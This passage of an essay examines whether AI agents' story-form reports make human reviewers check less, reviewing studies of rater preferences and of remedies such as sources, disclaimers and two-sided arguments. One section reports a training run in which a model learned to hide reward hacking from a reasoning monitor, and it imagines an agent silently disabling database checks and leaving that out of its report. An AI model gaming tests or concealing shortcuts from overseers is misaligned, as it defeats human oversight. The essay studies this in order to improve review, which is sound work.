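The exception was the collection that reflects Reddit users' preferences, where responses that offered anecdotes or encouragement instead of practical guidance won 10 percentage points more often. Perhaps only the encouragement mattered, since this feature doesn't separate it from anecdotes. Still, training on such data could produce a model that tells more anecdotes, while training on Chat Arena would probably produce one that uses more bullet points. Developers often mix several collections, which Movva and colleagues warn can give a model contradictory signals.

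If neither of two answers tells a story, a rater's choice between them doesn't show whether the rater likes stories. Models seldom tell stories by default, so most comparisons of AI answers probably do little to encourage or discourage storytelling. That could change if a developer asked for more varied answers.

Asking raters what they value would not show which styles they reward. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, studied 1,396 people who first said how much they cared about qualities such as factuality and creativity, and then rated 29,347 answers from 21 models. The survey did not ask about length, formatting or the wording of refusals, but these were linked to the ratings at least as strongly as textual measures of the qualities it did ask about. A rater could therefore sincerely put accuracy first and still reward a style, such as a numbered list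 or a story.

Developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict what people would prefer, and use its scores in place of new human ratings. *StoryAlign*, a 2026 study of how reward models judge stories, found that existing ones judge them poorly. They were better at judging fluency than creativity or characterisation, and tended to favour the more fluent story. Training an AI model on such scores would produce fluent prose more reliably than absorbing stories.

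The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes modern models as known for extensive formatting, with lists, line breaks and emojis. So the numbered migration report is closer than the story to what raters have taught models to write.

### Agents' accounts of their own work

Agents may report in story form far more often than chatbots answer in it, because agents have events of their own to recount. The migration agent has a night's work to describe, while a chatbot explaining gluten intolerance has no such events. If so, any effect of stories on checking would matter more.

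The raters' preference for structured formatting also may not apply to reports on technical work, because Movva and colleagues removed coding questions and others with objectively correct answers from their data. For a more direct measure, a company can sample its own agents' reports and count how many have a character, a problem and a resolution.

What an agent leaves out may matter more than the form it uses. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and overseers can read this text for signs of misconduct such as reward hacking, in which a model gets a good grade without doing the task as intended, for example by changing a test so that faulty code passes. Google found that training can make the reasoning a worse guide to reward hacking, according to its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

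The passage describes a small training run that was not part of any production model. The grader could see the model's reasoning, so the model risked a penalty if it wrote openly about a shortcut. During training, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. At the start, the model took 11.2% of its shortcuts without mentioning them, and by the end, 36.4%. If the total number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the number it didn't mention roughly quadrupled, from 11 to 46 for every 100 shortcuts it took at the start.

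An overseer who read only the reasoning would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start, which suggests the penalty made the model mention hacking less.

None of this is evidence about stories, because the researchers did not vary the form of the reasoning, and a model can omit a shortcut from a list as easily as from a narrative. The run also concerned reasoning that a model writes while it works, and reports written afterwards for a reader may differ. But close reading would not catch this kind of omission. If the migration agent had switched off the age checks for ten minutes to get the last records through, neither version of its report would reveal it. The engineer could verify every sentence in both without finding out, though the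 database's settings log would show the change.

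## Tests of ways to keep people checking

Careful readers can notice when a claim doesn't follow from its evidence, though they can't tell what a report leaves out. To help people notice such claims, researchers have had the AI argue against its own answer, added sources and warnings, and made people think before seeing the answer. These trials test the last step of the argument, that errors get through review. None compares stories with other formats, so a remedy that worked in a trial might still fail when the answer is a story.

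A remedy can make people accept fewer wrong answers just by making them reject more answers of every kind. Most of these trials report how often people accepted right answers and how often they accepted wrong ones. Those two rates are enough to calculate a rough d-prime, which measures how well people tell right answers from wrong ones, and so to check whether their judgement improved or they only became more suspicious.

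### Arguments for and against an answer

A two-sided explanation gives arguments for and against the AI's answer. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested this format on high-school graduates, who judged whether an AI's answers to eight problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry were correct. The problems came from the entrance exam for India's top engineering colleges and were too hard for most participants to solve, so they had to rely on what the AI wrote. Half of the AI's answers were wrong. The participants were in five groups of 25 and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

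| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d-prime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | about 0.2 |
| Answer and the model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | about 0.6 |
| Answer and a summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | about 0.4 |
| Answer and an argument for it | 74.0% | 58.0% | about 0.4 |
| Answer and arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% | about 0.5 |

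People accepted the fewest wrong answers with the two-sided explanation. Palod and colleagues conclude that only this format improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, but in their own figures, people who read the model's full reasoning did at least as well on d-prime, a measure of that ability. These readers accepted as many wrong answers as the group that saw no explanation, but many more right ones. The two-sided explanation made people less willing to accept answers than the full reasoning did, which is an advantage only where accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one.

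The paper also states that reasoning and one-sided arguments increased "false trust", which it defines as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. But that share was highest, at 47%, among people who saw only the answer.

The groups are too small to settle much, with only about 100 judgements of wrong answers in each. If the two formats worked equally well, a gap as large as the one between the one-sided argument (58.0%) and the two-sided argument (46.9%) would still arise by chance about one time in nine. A gap as large as the one between the two-sided argument and the answer alone would arise about three times in ten. The real chances are probably higher, because four judgements by one person are counted here as if they came from four people.

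The quality of the objections may matter more than whether there are any. In one problem the AI's answer was right, and the case against it only listed slips that somebody might make, such as forgetting to halve a result, without identifying an actual mistake. A similar objection to the migration report would be "The records may have been miscounted." "Equal totals don't show that the same customers arrived" is far more useful, because the engineer can act on it.

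Two-sided explanations may also help some reviewers and distract others. Among people who thought they could solve a problem given time, 64% of judgements were correct with a two-sided explanation and 47% with the answer alone. Among those who said they knew the answer immediately, the figures were 62% and 80%. These subgroups are tiny, but organisations usually choose reviewers for their expertise, so the second result is worth testing properly.

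An earlier trial of the format had less favourable results. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), 16 participants in each group each judged 20 claims that other people had written to be hard to verify. When ChatGPT's ordinary explanation was wrong, people who saw it judged 35% of claims correctly, compared with 56% for people who saw arguments for both sides. But when the ordinary explanation was right, showing both sides instead lowered accuracy from 87% to 73%.

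D-prime, a measure of how well people distinguished ChatGPT's correct answers from its wrong ones, was between 0.7 and 0.8 with either format. Two-sided explanations made people less inclined to agree with ChatGPT, but no better at telling when it was wrong. At these rates, two-sided explanations would produce more correct decisions only if ChatGPT were right less than 60% of the time.

Some of the participants' successes also depended on ChatGPT's weaknesses. In about 27% of the judgements they explained, people noticed that both arguments led to the same answer, because ChatGPT had revealed the true answer while supposedly defending the false one. At other times it defended the falsehood well. To support a false claim about the baseball manager Joe Torre, for example, it ranked him third in all-time wins, when he was fifth. Newer models probably reveal the true answer less often.

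### Sources and visible contradictions

Si and colleagues also gave one group passages from Wikipedia instead of an explanation. These readers were right 79% of the time on the claims ChatGPT had explained correctly and 54% of the time on the claims it had explained incorrectly, a d-prime of about 0.9. But reading the passages took two and a half minutes per claim, while reading ChatGPT's explanation took one. Reading both took as long as reading the passages alone and did not reliably improve accuracy.

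Most people won't read ten passages for every answer, but they might follow a link. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues had 308 people answer eight factual questions with help from a fictional AI called Theta, which was wrong half the time. Each of its answers came with a paragraph of explanation, three links, both or neither.

| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d-prime |
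|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | about −0.3 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | about −0.2 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | about 0.2 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | about 0.1 |

The negative values mean people accepted wrong answers more readily than right ones. They did so because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong, which made Theta's wrong answers sound more plausible.

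Explanations made people accept more of both right and wrong answers. Sources made them accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, and the difference between the two effects was statistically reliable (p = .002). Of the remedies tested here, sources have the best evidence that they help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

It is less clear how the links worked, because 189 of the 308 participants never clicked one. Some wrote that an answer without links made them suspicious, so the links may have worked partly as a sign of quality. When Theta was wrong, even people who clicked gave the right answer only 37% of the time, compared with 24% for people who had links but didn't click. The people who clicked may also have been more careful to begin with.

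The links in this trial also led to real pages that were mostly accurate. An agent's sources can be accurate without supporting its claim. For example, the engineer might follow a link from "no customer is missing or duplicated" to a page that correctly gives both totals as 48,200, but matching totals don't prove that claim.

Contradictions inside an explanation also seem to help people reject wrong answers. Theta told some participants that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at 213 million and the continent's at 430 million. People accepted 69.7% of wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves and 83.3% of those whose explanations were consistent. But the contradictions occurred naturally in three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers, so those three questions may just have been easier. No right answer came with a contradiction,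 so the study didn't test whether contradictions would also make people reject right answers.

If the effect is real, a company should be wary of having a model polish its agents' reports. A model asked to make the migration story read better might cut the warning about copying customers twice, which is the engineer's best clue.

### Disclaimers, highlighting and labels

A disclaimer is the easiest remedy to add, and in one task it did better than two more elaborate ones. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) had 400 people answer two logic questions from the American law school admission test and estimate the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. Everyone answered alone first, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. One group got the plain advice. A second got the same advice with a reminder to verify it, and a third got it with highlighting on words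 the model had been less likely to choose. The fourth group got advice that implied an answer without stating it.

The next table covers the logic questions, leaving out cases where people already agreed with the advice.

| Form of the advice | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | d-prime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% | about 0.3 |
| With a disclaimer | 71% | 44% | about 0.7 |
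| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | about 0.4 |
| With the answer only implied | 58% | 37% | about 0.5 |

In Bo and colleagues' trial, people who saw the disclaimer followed more of the right advice and less of the wrong advice. The disclaimer raised the trial's main measure, the rate of following right advice divided by the rate of following wrong advice, from 1.17 to 1.62 (p = .04). Highlighting and implied answers mostly made people follow less advice, whether it was right or wrong. Palod and colleagues summarise the trial as showing that such interventions fail to improve appropriate reliance, which leaves out the disclaimer's effect.

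One result at p = .04 is weak evidence when the researchers compared three remedies on two tasks, and the disclaimer did not reliably improve this measure in the jar task. Bo and colleagues also warn that people may learn to ignore a message they see every time, as an engineer probably would after six months of reading "remember to verify this" under every report.

The jar task shows that a remedy can discourage people from using advice at all. When the advice left out the final sum, the share of people who moved even slightly towards it fell from 91% to 67% for good advice and from 85% to 57% for bad advice. People also spent nearly twice as long on the advice, relative to the time they had spent on their first estimate.

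A larger experiment gives general warnings some support. In *Fakes of Varying Shades* (Nahar, Seo and colleagues, 2024), 419 people rated the accuracy of 18 AI answers, of which six were true, six contained subtle errors and six contained gross ones. For one question, the true answer was "white", the subtle error was "pale violet hue" and the gross one was neon green. Half the participants saw a warning with every answer that it might contain inaccurate information. The warning slightly lowered their ratings of the false answers but had no reliable effect on their ratings of the true ones, so it did more than make people suspicious of every answer.

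A warning did not help the students who read Marsh and Fazio's stories. Those students took a quiz later, whereas Nahar and colleagues asked for a rating right after each answer. Perhaps a warning helps only if people have to judge each item while it is in front of them. The difference could also be due to the stories themselves, and neither experiment can rule that out.

Labels that name an AI as the author have a poorer record. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025), the policy-message experiment mentioned earlier, also found that a label did not reliably change how accurate people thought a message was. The researchers had corrected the factual errors in the messages, so the experiment could not test whether a label helps people catch errors.

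When labels do have an effect, they seem simply to make people more suspicious. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) describes an experiment by Altay and Gilardi in which an AI label made people trust headlines less even when the headlines were true or a person had written them. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports that British adults rated the same text as less accurate when it had a label, which would help only if the text were wrong.

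Labels might matter more for stories, since Chu and Liu's readers argued back more when they knew an AI had written the story. Gallegos and colleagues expect labels to carry a larger penalty for personal, human-sounding messages than for the factual ones they used. But a label would give the engineer no new information, since the engineer already knows that an agent wrote the report.

### Making people think first

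Another approach is to make people think about the problem before they accept the AI's answer. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three ways of doing this. People looked at a photograph of a meal, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Its suggestion appeared at once in the ordinary designs. Each of the other three designs made people do one thing before they could see it, which was to give their own answer, wait 30 seconds or click a button.

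When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people followed it 64% of the time with the ordinary designs and 48% of the time with the three designs that made them think. Their overall success rate hardly differed (56% and 57%), so they must also have followed slightly less of the good advice, probably about 67% instead of 72%. That would raise d-prime, a measure of how well people told good advice from bad, from 0.2 to roughly 0.5. The three designs did not reliably differ from one another, so the study doesn't show that answering first works better than a short wait.

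On questions where the AI was wrong, people using the new designs that made them think found the right ingredient 27% of the time, compared with 49% for people with no AI. The designs therefore undid only part of the damage from wrong suggestions.

Answering first was not enough to stop people from accepting wrong advice in Bo and colleagues' trial either. Everyone committed to an answer before seeing the advice, but on the logic questions, the group given plain advice still switched to more than half of the wrong suggestions that contradicted their answers.

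The engineer can't answer first, because that would mean moving the database by hand, but could instead question the agent's approach. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step, which carried over into the draft. Before giving their final verdict, some people had to name an assumption behind a step in the plan. Others had to say what would happen if the most important step changed or failed. A third group did both, and a fourth just clicked "Proceed".

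Of these trials, this one is the closest to reviewing an agent's work, but its results are hard to interpret. People who named an assumption accepted fewer flawed drafts than people who answered the what-if question (p = .008), but neither group differed reliably from people who only clicked "Proceed". The what-if question may therefore have been slightly worse than no question.

In a second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the odds of giving accurate feedback were 55% lower for people who named an assumption than for the "Proceed" group. This analysis puts all four groups in exactly the opposite order from the raw results and reverses the finding that people did worse on tasks with errors. Both reversals would make sense if the analysis had accidentally predicted wrong answers instead of right ones, in which case it would favour naming assumptions. Until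 someone checks this, the trial is a poor basis for choosing a remedy.

Asking people which prompt they liked would not have shown which worked better, because they found the what-if question more helpful. In Palod and colleagues' study, people likewise called the one-sided argument helpful most often (83% of the time), but they also accepted the most wrong answers with it.

### Three designs and a new migration report

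For explanations, the evidence supports giving people sources they can open. The case for putting claims and their evidence before any story is inferred from Krause-Galoni and Rucker's finding that readers thought more about a story's arguments when these were grouped together. Nobody seems to have tested the order in an AI's answer. Where a missed error would have serious consequences, it is worth adding an argument against the answer that names a specific weakness, though reviewers will probably also reject more good answers.

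In AI debate, both sides should use the same format. The evidence for this is also indirect, and comes mainly from the mock jurors, who favoured a side when only that side presented its evidence in story order. A shared format should remove that advantage. Designers could require each side to state its claim, quote its evidence and answer the other side's best objection, in that order. To test whether format influences judges, researchers could run the same debates twice, swapping the two sides' formats the second time, and see whether the verdicts change.

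Someone who reviews an agent's work should have the logs beside the agent's account. No trial here tested logs, but the closest evidence is that people who read Wikipedia passages were misled less often than people who read ChatGPT's explanation of them. The logs should come straight from the database, because an agent that left something out of its account could leave it out of its evidence too. Few engineers will read thousands of lines, so software should pick out the important ones by a fixed rule, such as selecting every settings change and every restart.

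Applied to the migration, these ideas might produce a report like this:

1. Claim: no customer is missing or duplicated. Evidence: 48,200 records in each database. Weakness: equal totals could hide lost customers and an equal number of duplicates. Customer IDs compared: no.
2. Claim: blank dates of birth caused the 312 rejections. Evidence: 20 rejected records, all blank. Weakness: 292 not opened.
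3. Claim: the second import continued from where the first had stopped. Evidence: last line of the first import log and first line of the second, shown together.
4. Settings changed overnight, from the database's own log: 02:22 placeholder date added; 02:31 placeholder date removed; 02:40 blank dates allowed.
5. What happened: the agent's story, for anyone who wants it.

The first item states the flaw, so the engineer no longer has to find it. But somebody has to write the line about weaknesses, and an agent that had noticed this one would probably have compared the customer IDs itself. A second model could look for weaknesses instead, or the company could keep a standard list of checks for every migration. A script that compares the IDs would be better still, because it takes seconds and works however absorbing the report is.

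Scripts can't replace reviewers in judging whether an agent's summary of a contract is fair or its advice to a patient is sensible. For work like that, it would be useful to know whether the form of the agent's report affects how much reviewers check.

### A trial that an organisation could run

An organisation could run a fairly small experiment to test whether stories make its own reviewers check less. It would take several dozen reports on jobs its agents have done, have experts confirm what happened, and plant one realistic error in half of the reports. It would then write each report as both a story and a numbered list, with the same facts, any planted error and about the same length. A model could do the rewriting, but a person should check that no fact is missing from either version. For example, if the story includes the point where an import restarted, the list must include it too.

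Each reviewer would be randomly assigned to stories or lists and would judge 16 reports, eight of them wrong, with access to the same logs as in their normal work. Reviewers would get credit for rejecting a wrong report only if they named the error, so that someone who rejected everything would not appear careful. The correct reports matter too, because appropriate reliance includes following an AI when its advice is helpful, according to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025).

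Suppose reviewers accept 40% of wrong reports in list form, and the organisation wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 50% with stories. If every judgement were independent, it would need

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.5) ÷ (0.5 − 0.4)² ≈ 384

judgements of wrong reports in each group. The 1.96 sets the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 sets the 80% chance of detection.

But each reviewer makes eight of these judgements. If one person's judgements correlate at 0.1, the requirement rises by a factor of 1 + 7 × 0.1 = 1.7, to about 653 judgements per group, or 82 reviewers. With two groups, the trial would need 164 reviewers and, at five minutes per report, about 220 hours of staff time.

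The same 164 people could also test the four versions described earlier, which separate storytelling from layout, with 41 people reading each. That is enough people if stories have about the same effect in paragraphs as in numbered lists. Testing whether the effect differs would take many more.

A trial of this size could also detect a drop in d-prime of about 0.4, such as the fall from 1.1 to 0.7 in the first invented example, so the organisation would know which remedy to try. If stories made reviewers accept more right reports as well as more wrong ones, it could ask for stronger evidence before anyone signs. If stories made reviewers worse at telling right reports from wrong ones, it should change the format of the reports.

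A result of no difference would be less conclusive. If both groups accepted 40% of the wrong reports, stories could still raise acceptance by up to about seven percentage points. An organisation that can't tolerate seven more missed errors in every hundred needs a larger trial.

Reviewers who find an error in every second report will also soon expect one. In real work, errors may be much rarer, and people may check less. The organisation could follow up by adding a few reports with known errors, in both formats, to the ordinary queue and withdrawing them before anyone acts on them. Collecting enough judgements this way would take months, but they would come from reviewers doing their normal work.
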